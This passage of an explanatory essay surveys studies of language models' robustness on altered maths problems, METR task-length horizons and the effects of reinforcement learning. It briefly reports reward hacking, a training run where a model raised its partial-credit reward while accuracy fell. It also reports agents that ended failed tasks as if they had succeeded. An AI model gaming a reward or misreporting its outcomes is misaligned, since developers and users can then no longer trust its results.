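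A single failure on a variant is weak evidence that the change caused it if the model solves the original only some of the time. A model that has a 60% chance of solving either version will fail the variant 40% of the time after solving the original. To attribute failures to the change, experimenters therefore have to run both versions repeatedly or compare averages over many problems.

### Grade-school problems with new names, numbers and clauses

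Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular test of grade-school mathematics. They generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers and tested 25 models on them. They also wrote versions with one or two extra clauses that change the answer, and versions with a clause that looks relevant but isn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Only o1-mini and o1-preview are reasoning models.

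| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem with an irrelevant detail about size, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

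Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. They fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3.5, on problems with one added clause. The model got slightly better at those problems but worse at problems with two added clauses. They took this as a sign that more training data would not improve reasoning. But o1-preview already scored 94% on problems with two added clauses, so some combination of training and test-time reasoning had largely overcome the difficulty.

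*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change when the names and numbers changed. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. When the models wrote Python code to do the arithmetic, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect.

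This reply greatly weakens the evidence that new names and numbers alone make the models fail. It does not address the added or irrelevant clauses, which lowered accuracy much more, and Długosz and colleagues tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters.

Some of the supposedly irrelevant clauses may not be irrelevant, though. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the donation as irrelevant and mark o1-mini and o1-preview wrong for subtracting the donated items. A person might also subtract them, because "if" makes the donation sound like part of the question.

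### Larger puzzles with the same rules

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made puzzles larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In their river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

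The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude solved the five-disk tower almost every time but began to fail at about eight disks. It also failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models started writing less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

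In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the models were cutting very long answers short. When he asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly almost every time, though he ran few trials. He also pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had counted these impossible puzzles as failures.

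In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed river crossings with six or more pairs and towers with more than 12 disks. To answer the objection about length, they showed that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, well before a model would run out of space. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at about eight disks, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation.

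When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini on only solvable river-crossing puzzles, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger boat probably allows a simple routine that the model can repeat, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

A model's success rate can also fall sharply on larger towers without the model reasoning differently about them. A model that made each move correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, would finish five disks in 73% of runs but eight disks in only 8%. Failing at the Tower of Hanoi is evidence that a model can't dependably carry out a long procedure by hand, but it is little evidence about new kinds of problems, because the puzzle is one of the best known in computer science.

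### Competition problems in a changed setting

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared superficial and structural changes to the same difficult problems. They took all 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, from 1938 to 2024. For each problem, they made four versions with renamed variables and one with a changed setting that the same plan still solves. They tested 18 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

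One problem asks for the shape that gives a buoy the greatest volume for a fixed surface area. The renamed versions replace r and h with descriptive words, unrelated words, misleading words or strings of random letters. The changed-setting version replaces the buoy's two cones with a single shorter one. The solver can follow the same five steps, but the best ratio of height to radius changes from about 0.89 to about 1.55. The new ratio is the solution of an awkward cubic equation, whereas the old one has a neat formula, so some of the drop in performance on changed settings may come from messier algebra.

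Renaming lowered accuracy by a median of 2.1 percentage points, and changing the setting lowered it by 10.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.4% on the originals to 63.5% in the changed settings, Grok 4 from 60.1% to 45.5%, and o3 from 51.5% to 38.6%. The five strongest models each lost 10 to 12 points more from a changed setting than from renaming. The gap was also large for a newer model that Hao and colleagues added later.

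Faulty problems are unlikely to explain these falls of 10 to 15 points. o3 wrote the changed versions, and five copies of o3 checked each one. Hao and colleagues calculate that a faulty problem had almost no chance of passing, but they assume that the five copies make independent mistakes, which copies of one model probably don't. Their manual check of a tenth of the accepted problems is better evidence, and it found no serious errors. If that sample included about 105 changed versions, this result would be compatible with at most about 3% of the changed versions being faulty, which is too few to explain the falls.

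Among the problems that a model had solved in their original form, Hao and colleagues found a median failure rate of 40% after renaming and 70% after a change of setting. But overall accuracy barely changed after renaming, so the models must also have solved many renamed problems whose originals they had failed. Much of the 40% is therefore probably ordinary inconsistency, which models also show on repeated runs of an identical task, rather than sensitivity to names. Running the originals a second time would have measured that inconsistency, but Hao and colleagues ran each version once.

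Hao and colleagues also gave four models the opening of an expert's solution to problems the models had failed only in altered form. On renamed problems, the models succeeded only with the opening in 90 cases and only without it in 28. On problems with changed settings, the opening made no significant difference. They conclude that the models' main weakness is carrying a plan over to a new setting. The results fit this conclusion, but each opening stopped at the solution's first equation, so it may have contained very little of the plan.

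### New combinations of known skills

The changed Putnam problems can be solved with the same plan as the originals. A harder test requires the model to combine familiar steps in a way it has not seen. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) gives the example of finding the occupation of the business partner of a publication's new chief editor. A model may be able to look up each relation separately without ever having chained them in this order.

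Outsiders don't know what a commercial model trained on, so they can't tell which combinations are new to it. Researchers therefore often train their own models on narrow, artificial tasks and leave some combinations out of the training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The training puzzles had only three or four numbers. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a pass@32 of nearly 70% on puzzles with five numbers, and models reached about 40% on puzzles with six. The models could also use whole families of arithmetic patterns that the researchers had removed from the training set, such as A/B + C and its longer forms.

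This is real generalization, but it may not be dependable, since pass@32 counts a puzzle as solved if any one of 32 attempts succeeds. A pass@32 of 40% is compatible with a pass@1 anywhere from about 1.6% to 40%. The pass@1 would be about 1.6% if all the puzzles were equally hard for the model, and 40% if the model always solved 40% of them and never solved the rest.

Practising each skill separately does not seem to be enough. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that models must train on skills in combination before they can recombine them in deeper ways. When the researchers removed from reinforcement learning every task that reused intermediate results in one particular way, the model did worse on new, deeper tasks that required that kind of reuse. Putting some of the removed tasks back largely restored performance, and simple combinations helped more than complicated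 ones.

Some altered problems require a new skill rather than a rearrangement of old ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on multi-step tasks using search trees and graphs. The benefit held up on more lopsided trees and on graphs with a different rule for connecting points. Performance improved only modestly on tasks that required calculation in several dimensions or presented a tree problem as a story about clinic appointments.

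This looks like local reliability on a small scale. Practice carried over to new arrangements of the practised skills, but much less to tasks that needed other skills. A large commercial model starts with far more skills, so fewer tasks will need skills it lacks, but these experiments can't show how many.

### Which sensitivity has shrunk faster?

Changing the names and notation in mathematics problems now has little effect on models' scores. On the GSM-Symbolic problems, o1-preview's score fell by about three points, which could be chance with only 100 original problems. The drop on the Putnam problems was similar. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the AIME, an American school competition, in 13 ways, and Hao and colleagues report that it found frontier models largely resilient. Agents that use tools are less robust to rewording, since those in the Princeton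 study handled reworded instructions worse than failed tools.

Irrelevant sentences remained a problem for longer. They cost Gemma2-9b-it 65 points and o1-preview still 19.

On grade-school problems, models' sensitivity to added structure shrank even faster than their sensitivity to irrelevant sentences. Adding two clauses lowered Gemma2-9b-it's score by 45 points but o1-preview's by only two. On Putnam problems, changing the setting still lowered strong models' scores by 13 to 15 points. So renaming now has little effect even on hard problems, while changing the structure has little effect on easy problems but still has a large effect on hard ones. This comparison draws on studies that used different problems, and none of them tracked both effects across several generations of models on the same set.

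If the refinement view is right, the gap on Putnam problems should close as the gap on grade-school problems did. The gap was about as large for the strongest models of 2025 as for weaker ones, which counts against this. But Hao and colleagues gave each model one attempt and no extra test-time computation, and they did not test Opus 5 or Astra.

Higher accuracy on ordinary tasks does not guarantee robustness either. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), researchers altered the data and statistical evidence in scientific tasks that agents worked through over several turns. The accuracy of eight models fell by 34 to 53 points, but the agents' progress through the tasks fell by less than four. Measuring only progress would have missed most of the drop in accuracy. Because scientific answers depend on evidence, though, these drops are not a sign of sensitivity to superficial details.

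### What people would do

A fall in accuracy after an irrelevant change may mean that the model was matching the problem to a familiar form, but people also misread questions, and pupils learn that the numbers in a word problem are usually needed to solve it. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect a pupil who understood the mathematics to vary so much when only names changed, but they did not test any pupils.

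A fair comparison would test people and models on the same original and altered problems and measure how far each group's accuracy fell. If people also lost about 19 points to the irrelevant clauses, o1-preview's result would look like ordinary distraction. A one-point drop among people would greatly strengthen the suspicion that the model was matching familiar forms.

Shojaee and colleagues mention a case where human scores do help. People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models did worse. This suggests that some of the 2024 problems were in the models' training data, although different students took the two exams and may not have been equally able.

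Success on altered problems is also limited evidence. A model that solves the phone-call problem with any names, prices and distractions has shown that it can handle that kind of problem dependably, but not that it could find a plan for a kind it had never met. Even the changed Putnam problems require only a plan that already works for a published problem. If local reliability is the true outcome, a model could pass all of these tests and still fail on a new task family.

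## Success rate against the length of the task

A model that makes every Tower of Hanoi move with 99% accuracy is more likely to fail on a large puzzle than a small one, because the large one takes more moves. The same is true of any task made of many steps. This is one of the better arguments for the refinement view, because it implies that small gains in per-step accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks.

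### How small errors multiply

If a system gets each step right with probability q, it gets n steps in a row right with probability q^n. It has an even chance of completing roughly 0.69/(1 − q) steps without an error, so halving the error rate doubles that length. The length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the length ten times greater, but raises the score on a test of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points.

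The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that an error at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and that any error ruins the task. The third assumption is often false, since a programmer who breaks something can usually run the tests and fix it. Suppose a system with 99% accuracy on each step detects and repairs nine out of ten of its errors. Only one step in a thousand then leaves an unrepaired error, and the system's chance of finishing 70 steps rises from 49% to 93%. But the system has to detect an error before it can repair it, and the office agents in Thinkingbox ended most of their failed runs as if nothing were wrong.

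Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models can carry out a long task when given the plan and all the knowledge it requires. Models became more likely to make a mistake when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes, so errors were not independent. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering reduced it and let them carry out much longer tasks in one turn.

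This effect does not change the success rate if a single error is fatal, because the task has already failed by the time a second one occurs. It matters when errors can be repaired, because a system that has just made a mistake is more likely to make another while trying to recover. The fact that reasoning helps is evidence for the refinement view on execution, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of problem, because the system has to find the plan for those itself.

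### How METR measures a time horizon

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, uses human working time as its measure of length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The length of a task is the average time that people took when they succeeded at it, or an estimate if nobody did. METR runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success at length t:

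S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A 50% horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, though the model itself may need much more or much less time. The 80% horizon, where the curve passes through 0.8, equals h divided by 4^(1/β). With β = 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

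Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204. But the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, which the researchers took as a sign that models that sometimes succeed at difficult tasks can't reliably do moderately long ones. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart based on only 50% success does not address reliability at all, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success.

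He is right about the missing data. Kwa and colleagues wrote that their set of tasks was too small to measure time horizons at a 95% success rate with confidence. Showing that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time on one task, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about 300 runs with no failures. A few faulty tasks would also spoil a measurement at 99%, because a system can't score that high on a set in which 2% of the tasks are impossible.

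### A constant rate of failure

Without such data, the high-reliability horizons have to come from a model of how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already come. Success then declines like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

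S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so it can't match its one-day success rate on a two-day task just by doing two one-day tasks in a row.

The horizon for any success rate p is t = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), which comes from setting 2^(−t/h) equal to p and solving for t. The last column of the table applies this formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

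| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 83 seconds |

Beyond 90%, each further nine shortens the horizon about tenfold. To add a nine on a task of fixed length, an agent needs a half-life ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings. That is nearly two years at one doubling every seven months, or a little over a year at the more recent rate of one about every four months. This agrees with Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work, if the doubling time stays constant.

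Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But after reading transcripts of 63 failed runs, Kwa and colleagues reported that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating unsuccessful actions. Agents may recover often and still have a steady rate of errors they don't recover from.

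People's success rate fell more slowly than this curve predicts. In METR's data, it was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. With a half-life of an hour and a half, it would have been about 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper mistakenly gives 6.25%, which understates the contrast.) People may be better at repairing their errors. Ord also points out that the data combine people of different ability, which alone would make the decline look slower.

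A cleaner test makes the same kind of task longer and changes nothing else. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 10,664 runs and compared three shapes of decline. A constant failure rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success stayed high and then dropped sharply, and some strong models were almost perfect up to a critical length. None of the three shapes had a failure rate that falls as the task goes on, so the experiment doesn't rule that out. The kind of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model did.

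### Gaps wider than the model predicts

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, on a larger set, the estimates were "at least 16 hours" and 3 hours 6 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore 9% of the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 and at most 19% for Mythos Preview. With a constant failure rate, it would have been 32% for both models.

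Differences between tasks can produce such a gap even if Ord's model is right for every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, or 22% of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is short because the agent often fails on the harder half even when the tasks are short. At longer lengths, most of the successes come from the easier half, which keeps the 50% horizon high. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote.

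If this is the explanation, the agent is more useful than its 80% horizon suggests, provided someone can tell the easier half of the tasks from the harder half. On the easier half, the agent in the example would complete five-hour tasks 80% of the time.

A failure rate that falls as the agent gets further into a task would also widen the gap. Ord accepted this explanation in February 2026, when he wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" after all. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curve can't establish whether the failure rate falls. When the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for both Claude models, falling, constant or rising failure rates could all have produced the same curve, given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks.

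Repeated runs can test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task, so the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time should be half the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao estimates that for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, this length was only about 26% shorter than the ordinary horizon. Merlet Echavarría, whose preprint Zhao cites, required four successes and found that the horizon shrank by a factor of about 2.3 on average across models, rather than the factor of four that a constant failure rate would produce.

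Repeated runs of a task therefore have the same outcome more often than they would with a constant failure rate. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also noticed this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on one task had all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Opus 5 and Astra showed the same pattern in Thinkingbox, where most of their failures were on tasks they never solved.

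Zhao's two possible explanations are that the risk of failure rises during a task, for instance because errors build up, or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because METR never ran the same task at several lengths.

Zhao's results also depend on assumptions that nobody has checked, such as the assumption that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. On METR's newer set, the evidence against a constant or falling rate disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. Zhao wrote the preprint alone and reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. The mathematical point that the curve alone can't show a falling failure rate is better supported, because it follows from older results in survival analysis.

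### Two horizons do not make a trend

METR changed its tasks between its measurements of Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, so the rise from 9% to as much as 19% can't show that dependability improved. The version that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks and new software for running the models.

Zhao fitted curves to four of the same models on both sets, and the slopes imply these ratios of the 80% to the 50% horizon:

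| Model | Original tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 21% | 20% |

The ratio fell for every model, although the models themselves had not changed. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, Zhao's ratio of 25% is also far above METR's 9%. Zhao kept only tasks with at least two runs and weighted the data differently, so the choice of analysis can change the ratio by more than the difference between METR's figures for the two Claude models. Every ratio is still below the 32% that a constant failure rate predicts.

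The horizons are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there were few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. The estimate for Mythos Preview has no upper limit, so its 19% is a maximum.

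The human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis allowing for error in these times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth of horizons is much better established than any one model's horizon.

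Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones. This also casts doubt on the 14-minute figure in Ord's model. If a 5-minute task is about as hard for an agent as a 25-minute one, cutting a job into shorter pieces within that range will do little to make each piece more dependable.

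METR updated its chart again on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

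### Partial credit and repeated runs on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) varied the length of tasks and repeated each one. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four groups by estimated human time, from under 5 minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, one of which added a memory of earlier steps, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

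They propose four measures. The first, the reliability decay curve, is pass^k for each group of tasks of similar length. The second gives partial credit. For example, in a task about a slow database query, an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests.

Average credit in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a person needs may be a poor guide to difficulty in document work, since people take hours to read and compare files that a program can process in a few steps. In a pilot study, Khanal and colleagues noticed that human time and the number of steps an agent needs can differ widely. An agent could earn a credit of 0.71 on every task without finishing any, so that score is not evidence of dependability.

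The third measure is the variance in success across long tasks divided by the variance across short ones. It was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group, so Khanal and colleagues interpret a high value as a mark of capability. Differences in success rate alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a model solves each task either always or never. If it solves 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, the variances are 0.09 and 0.25, a ratio of 2.8. A weaker model that solves 50% and 15% has a ratio of about 0.5. The ratio mostly reflects how often each model succeeds, so a buyer should not use it to judge reliability.

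The last measure is meant to detect when an agent's behaviour breaks down. The strongest models had the highest rates, up to 19% of runs, which Khanal and colleagues suggest is because these models try more ambitious strategies. Their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within five steps, so it may also count some sensible changes of approach. It would miss an agent stuck in a loop with a single tool.

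Adding the memory did not help any of the ten models on long tasks, and it made some of them worse. This suggests that forgetting may not be the only reason agents fail on long tasks, but the experiment tested only one simple memory design and only open models.

### Longer is not the same as newer

One of the longest tasks in that experiment is converting software from Python 2 to Python 3, a newer version of the programming language. This takes a person hours, but programmers have done it many times and written about it at length. A puzzle game with unexplained rules may be a new kind of problem even if it takes a person only minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours, scored 0% on an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game.

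Even within one company, success depends more on the kind of work than on the length of the task. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, but their success rate ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work.

METR's tasks also favour the models. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of limitations, which includes that a program can score all the original tasks automatically and that very few of them are "punishing". Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires automatic scoring, so developers can train their models most easily on tasks like these. Both the refinement view and local reliability therefore predict that horizons on them will keep growing. The ceiling view also allows that growth, because its limit concerns new kinds of problem, and a longer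 task of a familiar kind may never reach it.

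## Training experiments: does reinforcement learning add ability or make existing ability dependable?

A model's score on automatically checked tasks doesn't show how it came to solve them. Researchers who train a model themselves can learn more by running it on the same problems before and after training. If training only makes occasional successes more frequent, pass@1 will rise while pass@k at a large k stays the same. If training adds ability, pass@k at a large k should rise too, because the model will solve problems it had failed in hundreds of attempts.

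### How a rewarded answer becomes more likely

Published experiments usually use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training problem, the model makes several attempts, often 8 or 16, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation.) GRPO uses these values to adjust the network so that every token in the successful attempts becomes slightly more likely in its context and every token in the failed ones slightly less likely.

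The reward applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt also becomes more likely. But detours occur in failed attempts too, which make them less likely, and over many attempts these effects tend to cancel. Helpful steps occur more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so their gains accumulate.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that training mostly changed the model's probabilities at the points where it was undecided. Verma scored 2,048 tokens of mathematical working with Qwen3-14B before and after training, and the most uncertain tenth of the tokens accounted for 70% of the total change in log-probability. This is partly because a token that already has a probability of 99.9% has almost no room to rise. The result still fits the idea that training settles choices between options of similar probability,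 which is also where repeated runs of the same task tend to diverge.

### No success, no signal

If all 16 attempts fail, nothing remains after GRPO subtracts the average, and the group has no effect on the model. The same happens if all 16 succeed. With solve probability p, a group of n attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n − p^n. For n = 16, this gives:

| Solve probability | Groups that contain both a success and a failure |
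|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.997% |
| 9 in 10 | 81% |
| 999 in 1,000 | 1.6% |

A task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts therefore yields about one useful group in every 63, and a task it never solves yields none, however long training continues. The model learns mostly from tasks it already solves some of the time, and it learns to solve them more often.

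At the bottom of the table, where a model succeeds 99.9% of the time, training again has little to learn from, because failures are as rare as successes are for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, makes failures ten times rarer, so finding one takes about ten times as many attempts unless developers can find harder versions of the task on which the model still fails.

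*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) tested whether the mix of successes and failures matters by steering training towards groups of attempts with a more informative success rate. Qwen3-14B reached the ordinary method's best score after 170 training steps instead of 300. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B needed 140 steps instead of 230. The comparison doesn't include repeated training runs from different random starts, so the exact reduction in steps is uncertain.

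### Ways to get a signal on unsolved tasks

Developers can give partial credit. *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes "almost-there" attempts, in which the reasoning is mostly correct but a minor error near the end makes the answer wrong. An all-or-nothing reward gives these the same score as hopeless attempts. The verdict in the Thinkingbox office tasks combines several checks, so with partial credit an agent could earn most of the reward by getting all but one record right.

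The model may learn to collect partial credit without finishing the task. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a reward with several parts, Verma recommends making the reward depend on correctness. That prevents the exploitation but weakens the training signal on the tasks for which developers wanted partial credit, because the model never gets those right.

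Practising on easier problems can also help a model learn to solve harder ones. Suppose a problem requires two insights, and the model has one chance in a thousand of finding each. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so practising on that problem alone gives it almost no successes to learn from. It will solve a problem that needs only one of the insights about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on such problems raises the chance of finding each insight to one half, the model will solve the original problem about one time in four. This calculation assumes that the model can combine the two insights without further practice, which *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* gives some reason to doubt.

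The no-signal argument doesn't establish a ceiling on what a model can learn, mainly because it applies only to one task at a time and to the model as it stands. A task that gives no signal today may give one after the model has trained on intermediate tasks. Somebody has to supply those tasks, however. If the developers did not foresee a kind of problem, nobody will have supplied them on purpose, and the model will depend on skills it picked up elsewhere.

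Distillation avoids the difficulty in another way. A stronger model writes out solutions, and the developers train a weaker one to reproduce them token by token. The weaker model learns from correct working that it might never have produced itself. But a company whose model is already the best available has no stronger model to learn from, and would have to use solutions written by people or rare successes that its own model found in a very long search.

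### Better with one attempt, worse with 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics set, a model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher before reinforcement learning than after it when allowed 128 attempts per problem.

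Yue and colleagues also trained a model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. Its pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 fell as training went on.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, as a made-up example shows. Before training, a model solves 40 of 100 problems 50% of the time, another 40 problems 2% of the time, and the last 20 never. Training raises the success rate on the first 40 to 90%. Among the 40 rarely solved problems, it raises the rate to 20% on half and lowers it to 0.01% on the other half. Pass@1 rises from 21% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from 80% to about 60%. The share of problems that the model solves ten times in a row rises from almost nothing to 14%, so a customer would much prefer the trained model.

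The lower pass@256 would matter more to the developer because further training depends on rare successes. If training lowers the model's success rate on a problem from one in 50 to one in 10,000, further training will have almost no successes to reinforce.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100% and more had a rate of exactly zero, with fewer in between. The untrained model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Less varied output explains part of the loss. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature to make its output as varied as before training, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's. They also report that the untrained model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them, but they tested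 this on only two problems.

They conclude that a trained model's reasoning ability is bounded by its base model. Even if they are right, the trained models were far below that bound. With each of the six training algorithms they compared, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the untrained model's pass@256, which left a lot of room to make existing ability more dependable before adding new ability became necessary.

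### The same comparison in 2026

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder version of the result on 120 AIME problems. Training raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8% but barely changed its pass@256, which went from 61.6% to 61.4%. For Qwen3-8B, pass@1 rose from 19.8% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 66.8%, or about two problems. At 128 attempts, both models still scored higher than they had before training.

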